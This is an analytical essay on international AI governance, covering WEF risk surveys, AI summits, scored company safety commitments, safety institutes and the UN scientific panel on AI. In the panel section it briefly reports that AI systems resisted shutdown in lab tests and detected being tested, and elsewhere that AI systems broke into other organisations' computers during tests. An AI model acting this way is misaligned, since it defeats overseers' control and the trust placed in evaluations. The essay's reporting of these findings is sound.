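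Every January, shortly before Davos, the Forum publishes a ranking of global risks based on a survey of how people perceive them. For the 2026 edition, more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and other fields gave their views on 33 risks. The *Global Risks Report 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026) ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten.

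The same risk ranked 8th when respondents chose the top risk for 2026 and 30th for the next two years, but the two rankings come from different questions. For the 2026 ranking, each person named one risk, and 4% named AI, or about 52 people out of 1,300. For the two-year ranking, respondents judged the severity of each risk. A few dozen very worried people can therefore put AI in the top ten for 2026 while barely changing its average severity score.

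Averages are a poor way to find possible catastrophes. Suppose 100 people score two risks from 1 to 7. For AI, 90 give a 3 and 10 give a 7, so the average is (90 × 3 + 10 × 7) ÷ 100 = 3.4. Everyone gives pollution a 4. Pollution ranks higher, though nobody considers it catastrophic, and the ranking doesn't show that a tenth of the group, rightly or wrongly, gave AI the highest possible score.

The survey shows what this group worries about and how its worries change. Recent news seems to affect the rankings strongly, so a change in rank is weak evidence that the danger itself has changed. Conflict between countries over trade and economic power rose eight places, to first, in the two-year ranking after a year of uncertainty over trade policy. Critical change to the Earth's natural systems fell seven places, to 24th, although those systems had presumably not become more stable.

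The categories also overlap. The Forum suggests that respondents may have seen AI's dangers as still distant, or as part of more current risks such as war and misinformation. In the two-year ranking, misinformation came 2nd and cyber insecurity 6th, and AI makes both worse. Someone who feared AI-written computer viruses most could reasonably have given cyber insecurity a high score and AI a low one.

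This ambiguity became important in the autumn of 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Tech giants call for collective cyber defence action, and other cybersecurity news* (2026) reports that in September, Microsoft, OpenAI, Alphabet, Anthropic and Amazon warned that AI-driven attacks would become more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that by late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency considered these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

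These attacks don't prove the respondents wrong. They could be called complacent for ranking AI 30th or prescient for ranking cyber insecurity 6th. The survey would be easier to judge if respondents also gave probabilities for specific events by specific dates, such as the probability that an AI-assisted attack will close a major hospital for a week before 2028. As it stands, a government should not use the ranking to decide how much to spend on AI safety.

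### From AI governance to AI adoption

The Forum's most direct attempt to influence how companies build AI began at a summit on generative AI in San Francisco in April 2023. The participants produced 30 recommendations on responsible development, called the Presidio Recommendations. In June the Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance, whose stated purpose was the responsible design and release of transparent and inclusive AI systems.

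The alliance published three briefing papers in January 2024. One set out the Presidio AI Framework, which divides a generative AI model's life into phases, from collecting data and building the model to releasing it, adapting it and putting it into products. The framework assigns safety measures to each phase and recommends taking them as early as possible, which software engineers call "shifting left".

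For example, the company that builds a model should look for dangerous behaviour before release, rather than leave that to a bank that later uses the model in a chatbot. The bank would still have to test its own product, because its changes could introduce new faults. This advice is sensible and clarifies who is responsible for what.

I have not found a company or government that reports using the framework. Companies helped write it, and some surely follow similar practices, but they may have done so before it was written. The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* has a timeline that includes the briefing papers but names no adopter. One might exist without advertising it, but the Forum is keen to publicise its successes and would probably mention one.

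The body has dropped "governance" from its name and is now called the AI Global Alliance. The World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance* page leads with "responsible and impactful AI adoption" to transform industries and strengthen national competitiveness. The alliance's workstreams still include governance and the safety of advanced systems, along with business transformation, competitiveness and energy. The alliance claims more than 600 member organisations on its home page, but more than 500 on the page with its timeline.

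Its recent reports fit the new emphasis. A November 2025 report on AI agents had the subtitle "Foundations for Evaluation and Governance", and its successor in May 2026 was "A Playbook for Trusted Adoption, Authorization and Scaling". The playbook is one of seven reports listed for the first half of 2026. Judging by their titles, which are a crude guide, the other six deal mostly with business value, national competitiveness and infrastructure. Companies do need advice on adopting AI safely, but helping them use more AI is a different job from deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

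The Forum still works on the second question through its Global Future Council on AGI, which Bengio chairs with Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The council publishes short papers on subjects such as human control of AI, international collaboration and the signs that should prompt governments to act. Benjamin Larsen, who leads the council's work at the Forum, described its aim as helping people make better decisions.

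### What the Forum counts as success

After Davos 2026, the Forum published a list of five areas in which the meeting had produced tangible outcomes. The AI entry is headed "Real-world AI, not speculation" and concerns MINDS, a programme that recognises organisations for useful applications of AI. MINDS had grown to 33 organisations, and the Forum published a paper on what they had achieved. The entry's example is a medical consultation system from the Chinese company Ant Group, with 90% diagnostic accuracy and 80% less time spent searching the literature.

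The programme rewards companies for using AI well. These may be good products, and Ant Group's could help patients, but the entry doesn't mention anyone delaying a dangerous system or any developer making a safety commitment. The closest it comes is a remark that successful deployment requires robust governance. A new initiative on oceans that year produced more, since it came with memorandums of understanding with the government of the United Arab Emirates and a coalition of companies working on water.

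### Is convening worth the trouble?

Davos has sometimes helped people reach agreements and start projects. In January 1988 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey, whose countries had nearly gone to war over the Aegean the year before, met there and signed a declaration committing them to avoid another such crisis. In 2000 Gavi, the alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, launched at Davos with a $750 million pledge from the Gates Foundation.

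Even so, the Forum deserves only part of the credit. The Greek and Turkish leaders had been in contact before they met, and relations soured again fairly soon. Gavi's founders had planned it for more than a year and could have launched it elsewhere. Davos gave both efforts a convenient place and an audience. Gavi also had money, staff and vaccines to buy, which a panel discussion doesn't provide.

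The argument for holding meetings on AI is that rivals and governments will need to trust one another before they can agree to slow down, and that building trust takes years of conversation. Hassabis was right when he said on the panel that slowing down requires coordination. A neutral meeting place could be valuable in a crisis, particularly for Americans and Chinese, who have few others. This argument is reasonable, but it would justify almost any meeting, and it applies best to people who don't already know each other.

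The most detailed academic study of the Forum is *Discreet Power* (2018), in which the anthropologist Christina Garsten and the sociologist Adrienne Sörbom drew on interviews and their own observation of its activities. They found that the Forum influences which problems leaders discuss and how, but has no mandate to carry out its ideas. It has to persuade others to act, which makes its position fragile. They also argued that this influence is hard to reconcile with democracy, because nobody elected the people who exercise it.

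Their account counters both the view that Davos secretly runs the world and the view that it does nothing. It also explains why the Forum would rarely leave the kind of evidence a sceptic wants, since its influence passes through people who make decisions elsewhere.

Critics also object to who gets to take part. The Forum chooses its guests and charges companies for access, so people who lose their jobs to AI are far less likely to be heard than people who sell it. The alliance's workstream on advanced systems brings together AI producers and chief science officers to develop technical guardrails. They have the necessary expertise, but they would also be subject to those guardrails. A body that depends on companies' fees has a reason to avoid guardrails that would cost those companies much money, though I know of no case in which a sponsor made the Forum weaken one.

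The complaint about follow-up is the strongest, and the Forum could easily address it. The next annual meeting runs from 18 to 22 January 2027, and Beddoes said at the end of the panel that she hoped to interview Amodei and Hassabis again. She could begin by asking what each company has done to slow down since the last panel, and the Forum could publish the answers next to what they said in 2026.

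## What did the government AI summits produce, and did companies keep their promises?

Unlike the World Economic Forum, the governments that hold AI summits can pass laws, but they have mostly used the summits to sign declarations and collect promises from companies. The promises are the better test of whether summits matter, because researchers have scored the companies on them item by item.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

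At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety. No major AI power refused. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the signatories agreed to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop their own policies in response. They also wanted more transparency from companies building frontier models. The declaration set no penalties for breaking these commitments. The summit's lasting products were the International AI Safety Report and the first government AI safety institutes, which Britain and the United States announced around the same time.

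In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that made innovation and inclusivity goals alongside safety. China is not on the list of leaders in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The companies promised more than the governments did. On the first day of the Seoul summit, the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including firms from China and the Middle East, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, sets out the terms. Each company would publish a safety framework naming the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The thresholds were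 due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

France called that meeting the AI Action Summit, and although the Seoul promises were due there, the hosts had other priorities. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, launched at the summit with an initial $400 million. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with national security.

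India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. The text was voluntary and dealt mainly with access to AI, economic growth and social uses, which probably made it easier to sign. Countries with few AI companies have good reasons to care about access. Companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These promises are useful, but they commit the companies to less than their promise in Seoul to stop if a model was too dangerous.

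Some governments still want binding rules. In September 2026, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, issued a declaration calling for compulsory tests and outside reviews of the most capable models, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Britain and France, which hosted the Bletchley and Paris summits, did not sign, nor did the United States, China or Russia.

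### The safety institutes

Safety institutes are the summits' most concrete result. These government teams test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and work on better tests. They have technical staff and budgets, and some companies let them examine models before release, but the institutes can't block a release.

The summits deserve only part of the credit for the institutes. Britain built its institute out of a task force it had set up earlier in 2023, and President Biden was already preparing an executive order on AI. But other countries copied the idea of an institute, and in November 2024 the United States hosted a working meeting of the growing network.

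At least one company has changed a product because of an institute's tests. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of that computer remotely. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Few advisory bodies can show a change this specific, though this is OpenAI's own account and someone else might have found the flaws later.

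### What happened to the American institute

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its emphasis away from safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). It now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name fits an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*).

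The centre's leadership has also changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the administration hired and fired a director within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Since then the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has served as acting director as well, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

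The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but the White House has been taking a larger role. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, described a looser arrangement in which the centre's officials report informally to a White House office.

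The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It may still be testing models and telling companies what it finds. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, as ABC News notes. It does need money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. But unless the centre publishes its results, outsiders can't tell whether the critics are right.

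The centre's access to models has nevertheless grown. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A month later, an executive order created a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave the centre's parent body only a consultative role. It is unclear whether the centre's tests will be part of the scheme.

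The Commerce Department can also use export controls, a stronger tool than testing. Within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, the department ordered the model suspended on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The order was an export-control directive, and the power to issue it did not come from the AI summits.

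### The White House commitments of 2023

Governments also collected promises outside the summits. In July 2023 the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from seven companies. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight commitments:

- test models for dangers, including with outside experts
- share information about risks with other companies and governments
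- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-made audio and images
- report publicly on what models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on each, making 480 judgements. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

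The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief could use to run a model without the developer's safeguards. The abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and the results give 23%, because Palantir has zero in one place and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the American safety institute. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

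The highest average score, 92% for labelling AI-made content, is misleading because eight of the companies received all four points for labelling audio and image output even though they made no audio or image models. Those four points add 13 percentage points (4 ÷ 30) to a company's total score.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may protect its weights well and have good reasons not to describe how. The commitments' vague wording also made scoring difficult. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

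The scores also don't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour, since a company could have scored well by carrying on as before. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for instance, but they already had a commercial reason to. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The researchers suspect that the first group's practices fitted the commitments better.

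### The Seoul promise

The Seoul promise is easier to check because the companies promised to publish a safety framework. Four more companies joined the original 16. By the spring of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute found that France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework more than two years after signing.

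The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test by asking whether companies had met every part of the promise. It found that most had not, including Meta and xAI, though both had published something.

Some companies would have published frameworks without Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first such policies to September 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had one before the summit. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first half of February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. This timing is good evidence that the promise led them to publish, or at least to publish then. Their publication of these frameworks is probably the clearest effect any summit has had on what companies do.

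The frameworks themselves are mostly weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it never mentioned the subject, to 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to a lack of known methods.

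The companies scored close to zero on searching for kinds of risk not yet identified. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe" that can't be measured. Most frameworks didn't mention a senior executive responsible for risk. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken its promise.

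Stelling and colleagues judged only what the frameworks contained, so a careful company that wrote little would score badly. A company could also earn marks for promising an outside audit and then hire a poor auditor. Companies may not keep the promises in their frameworks, either. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third.

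### The latest scores

The newest scores come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover much more than the Seoul promise. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

| Company | White House commitments: *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* | Seoul frameworks: Stelling and colleagues | Overall safety practices: Future of Life Institute |
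|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI could document 83% of the actions it had promised, while its written plan scored 33% against standards from much older industries. The two scores are compatible because they measure different things, but a company that quotes only the first is choosing the measure that is easier to do well on.

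The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, which is more worrying than any of the grades. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In Seoul in May 2024, all four had promised to stop if they couldn't keep risks below their thresholds, without any such condition. They can reasonably argue that a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones, but that concern was just as reasonable when they signed.

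The grades call for some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own controls. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". Five of the nine companies answered the survey, which shows some interest, but Tegmark has a stake in claiming influence because his institute would get the credit.

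### The summer of 2026

At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders. They discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented.

The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on children's safety online, which covered chatbots that adapt to a child's age and joint action against AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Although officials had updated the questionnaire for the G7's own Hiroshima AI Process in May, the leaders' texts didn't mention the process, under which companies publish detailed answers about how they manage risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had sent in answers, but Meta and Mistral had not. The leaders could have asked those two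 companies why at the lunch, but the adopted texts don't indicate that anyone did.

Three weeks later the United Nations held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Its mandate was to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, so there was no reason to expect it to produce rules. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, reported that Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as the priorities.

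Six months of consultation beforehand had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to give first place to capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. This suggests that a global agreement devoted only to frontier risks would have trouble attracting governments. A government that wants more computers and trained officials may also care about safety, and may need those officials to act on it.

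Tanner and colleagues' summary of a private event later that month reports mixed views of the meeting. Some participants were encouraged that all 193 UN member states had a seat at an international AI forum for the first time, and several saw the first real opportunity for poorer countries to shape how the world governs AI. Others found the discussions abstract and couldn't see where they would lead. The scientific panel that reported to the meeting has a three-year term, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

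Both readings are correct. A country that is left out of a meeting can't influence it, and the G7's membership leaves most countries out. But attending achieves little if the meeting decides nothing, and the United States sent only a working-level delegation. The United States and China were also building their own groups. In June, the United States and 34 other nations signed a pro-growth statement on AI, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

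The week in Geneva also included the first meeting of the AI for Good Global Commission. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunications agency, had launched it a few days earlier. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The commission gave priority to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. It has no obvious role in deciding whether a frontier model is safe, and it is too new for anyone to have traced a decision to it.

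### Do voluntary promises become law?

Defenders of voluntary promises say that such promises prepare the ground for legislation. Safety frameworks are their best example. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Both sets of rules appeared within a year and a half of the Seoul summit.

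It is harder to say how much Seoul contributed, because a California senator had introduced a bill requiring written safety plans in February 2024, three months before the summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their own plans by that February, and these may well have shown legislators what they could reasonably demand. The governor later vetoed the bill.

The law also has a weakness carried over from the promises. Fining a company for breaking its own framework gives its lawyers a reason to write one that is hard to break. A company that says it "may consider" a pause can carry on without violating its framework. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

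Other parts of SB 53 apply regardless of what a company chose to write. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours in ordinary cases. Not every company had adopted such a rule voluntarily. OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute show no written requirement of its own to notify any outside body. The prospect of enforcement also seems to have somewhat influenced the frameworks. As the American and European deadlines approached, five leading companies published or updated fuller versions, though some still lack measurable thresholds and independent audits.

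In Washington, the voluntary commitments that companies made in 2023 have so far led to another voluntary accord. The companies that signed in 2023 said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had admitted that their systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests, Trump and leaders of six companies signed a new accord of less than 400 words. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a committee of each board review the results, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

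Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties, and Microsoft didn't sign it. Elon Musk, who signed it, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", AFP reported. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

An outside auditor could make this accord better than the 2023 commitments, provided the companies publish the audit's findings. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The study that scored the 2023 commitments found the same gap, and suggested that companies publish a progress report six months after making a promise. For the September accord, that would be the end of March 2027.

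## Do international scientific panels on AI change what governments do?

Governments that want to regulate AI need to know what it can do, and the companies that build it know the most. Two international scientific panels, the one behind the International AI Safety Report and a newer one at the United Nations, give governments another source of information by reporting what researchers agree and disagree about.

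Governments are more likely to use findings if they chose the questions and saw the drafts. But outsiders have little reason to trust findings that governments could have altered. Tony Oweke writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that too much government involvement can compromise the science, while complete isolation from governments can make it irrelevant to them. Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows the subject well but was not a neutral observer.

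### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. On 12 February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. An American diplomat said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

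That objection seriously handicaps the panel, because American companies build many of the leading models. Two Americans sit on the panel, but members serve in a personal capacity, so their agreement doesn't commit the US government to anything.

Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, leads the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The panel can publish shorter thematic briefs between its yearly reports. The resolution that created the panel excludes military uses of AI, so the panel can't assess autonomous weapons.

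The panel first met in March and had to report by July. Its members divided into seven working groups and held one meeting in person, in Madrid. In June, Bengio told the General Assembly how the panel handled disagreements (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Each member could read the whole draft at the end and have an objection printed in the report, but nobody could veto the report. No member asked for an objection to be printed. Ressa warned that 40 people who must agree settle on middle positions, so governments should treat the findings as the minimum of what worried the panel.

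### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded in its preliminary July report that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

The panel's most serious warnings concern AI agents. It found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence that they are safe.

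Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.

Power over AI is also concentrated. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. AI has already harmed people who have no say in how companies build it. The panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also links chatbots that flatter their users to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

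The panel acknowledged what it didn't know. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs or wages. The panel couldn't say how much AI increases the risk that terrorists will create a pandemic. It counted more than 40 kinds of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, but found little evidence about whether they work. It warned that governance without measurement risks becoming symbolic.

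Policymakers therefore face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. If they act now, they may guard against dangers that never arrive, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to act. Studies of AI and jobs, for example, can take a year or two, and by then companies have released several new generations of models.

Little of this was probably new to specialists, since the panel's task is to summarise existing research. The report is more useful to a ministry that has no AI scientists of its own and would otherwise depend on AI companies or a larger country for advice.

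### Should the panel make recommendations?

The panel makes no policy recommendations, partly by the co-chairs' choice and partly because its mandate calls for reports that are relevant to policy without prescribing it. Bengio and Ressa vigorously defended the restriction when they presented the report on 1 July, according to the United Nations transcript of the briefing.

Bengio argued that recommendations would politicise the panel and damage its ability to supply evidence. He said facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences. Scientists can estimate how likely a danger is, but they have no special authority over how much danger a country should accept for the sake of growth. Ressa added that governments as different as those in Washington and Beijing can use the report because it prescribes nothing. The UN has also given the policy discussion to a separate body, the Global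 Dialogue on AI Governance.

Governments wanted different things from the panel. At the June meeting, Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, asked whether the report would contain concrete, actionable recommendations. India endorsed the bloc's statement, then told the panel to avoid prescribing policy. Any recommendation specific enough to be useful would probably have upset some of the governments that voted for the panel.

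Journalists at the launch questioned whether the panel would change what governments do. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why it hadn't said whether an international body should test new models before release. The question was urgent because the US government had restored access to two suspended Anthropic models the night before. An AFP reporter pointed out that climate scientists had spent decades describing climate change and that this hadn't worked. Bengio replied that many scientists, including Ressa and himself, take part in policy debates outside the panel.

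In practice the panel has gone beyond description. In its report, it says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, calls a UN platform for dialogue with AI developers a promising option, and suggests that a Global Fund on AI may help poorer countries. The Tech Policy Press critique *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* treats the fund as the panel's own proposal, although the panel attributes the idea to the Secretary-General. If readers will find recommendations in the report anyway, the panel might as well explain the reasons for them.

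The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) offers a better model than silence or advocacy. It doesn't prescribe policy either, but it tells governments what a goal would require. In 2018 it calculated that limiting warming to 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. Governments could still reject the goal, but the calculation made it hard for them to claim that a small cut would meet it.

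AI has no agreed goal like 1.5°C and no single quantity like emissions, so the UN panel can't simply copy this. It could still tell governments which tests an inspector would need to detect a particular danger, how long they would take and what access to the model they would require. Governments would still decide, but they would find it harder to choose a policy that couldn't work.

### How the climate panel differs

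Both panels summarise research for governments, but governments have much more control over the IPCC. The comparison below draws on the Council on Foreign Relations and, for how the climate summaries are approved, on *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026).

| | Climate panel (IPCC) | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
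| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line; scientists remain responsible for the evidence | The panel's own members |
| How long a cycle takes | Six to seven years | One year, with briefs in between |
| Who sets the rules | A plenary of all member governments | The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs |
| How findings reach a negotiation | Through the scientific advisory body of the UN climate convention, whose members negotiate treaties | Through a presentation to the Global Dialogue, which negotiates no treaty |

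When governments have to approve a summary, they can argue over every sentence, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the process has become harder as climate change has become more political. Bengio mentioned this arguing as a reason for keeping science and policy apart. But a government can't easily dismiss a summary it has approved.

Even that benefit is limited. Governments approved the summary of the 1.5°C report in October 2018, which committed them to the facts but not to acting on them. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

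The AI panel's main advantage is speed. A seven-year reporting cycle would be too slow for a technology whose test scores can rise more than fivefold in 16 months. But a fast report leaves outside scientists less time to find mistakes, and the thematic briefs receive even less scrutiny.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise before the UN settled the panel's design. Experts would write the yearly report, and a separate advisory council could review and annotate it. Governments would then have had to put their objections in writing, where readers could judge them. The UN instead chose a more independent panel with weaker ties to policymakers.

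### What the climate panel has changed

The IPCC began work in 1988 and published its first assessment in 1990. Governments agreed the UN climate convention in 1992, and in 1997 the Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on rich countries' emissions. The protocol took effect in 2005. The science may have led to these treaties, but environmental campaigns and public concern were growing at the same time.

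Britain's net-zero law is better evidence of influence on a particular decision. In October 2018, a week after the IPCC published its 1.5°C report, ministers cited it when they asked their official climate advisers whether to tighten the national target. The advisers used the report's figures to work out what Britain would have to do and recommended net zero by 2050, which Parliament adopted as the target in June 2019. The report shaped the advice but didn't prompt the request, which ministers had announced months earlier they would make once the report was out.

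Governments had also asked for that report, as part of the 2015 Paris climate deal, and were waiting for its findings. Britain had a committee whose job was to turn those findings into a national target. The UN's AI panel has nothing comparable yet.

The AFP reporter was still right that decades of climate science haven't solved the problem. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. They might have risen further without the IPCC, though nobody can say by how much. A scientific panel can therefore influence treaties and national laws while the harm it warns about gets worse.

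### How independent is the UN panel?

Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. They include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of a Microsoft research lab (Dawn, *UN unveils independent panel on AI*, 2026). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have barred such people, and anyone with direct ties to a government, from the main expert committee.

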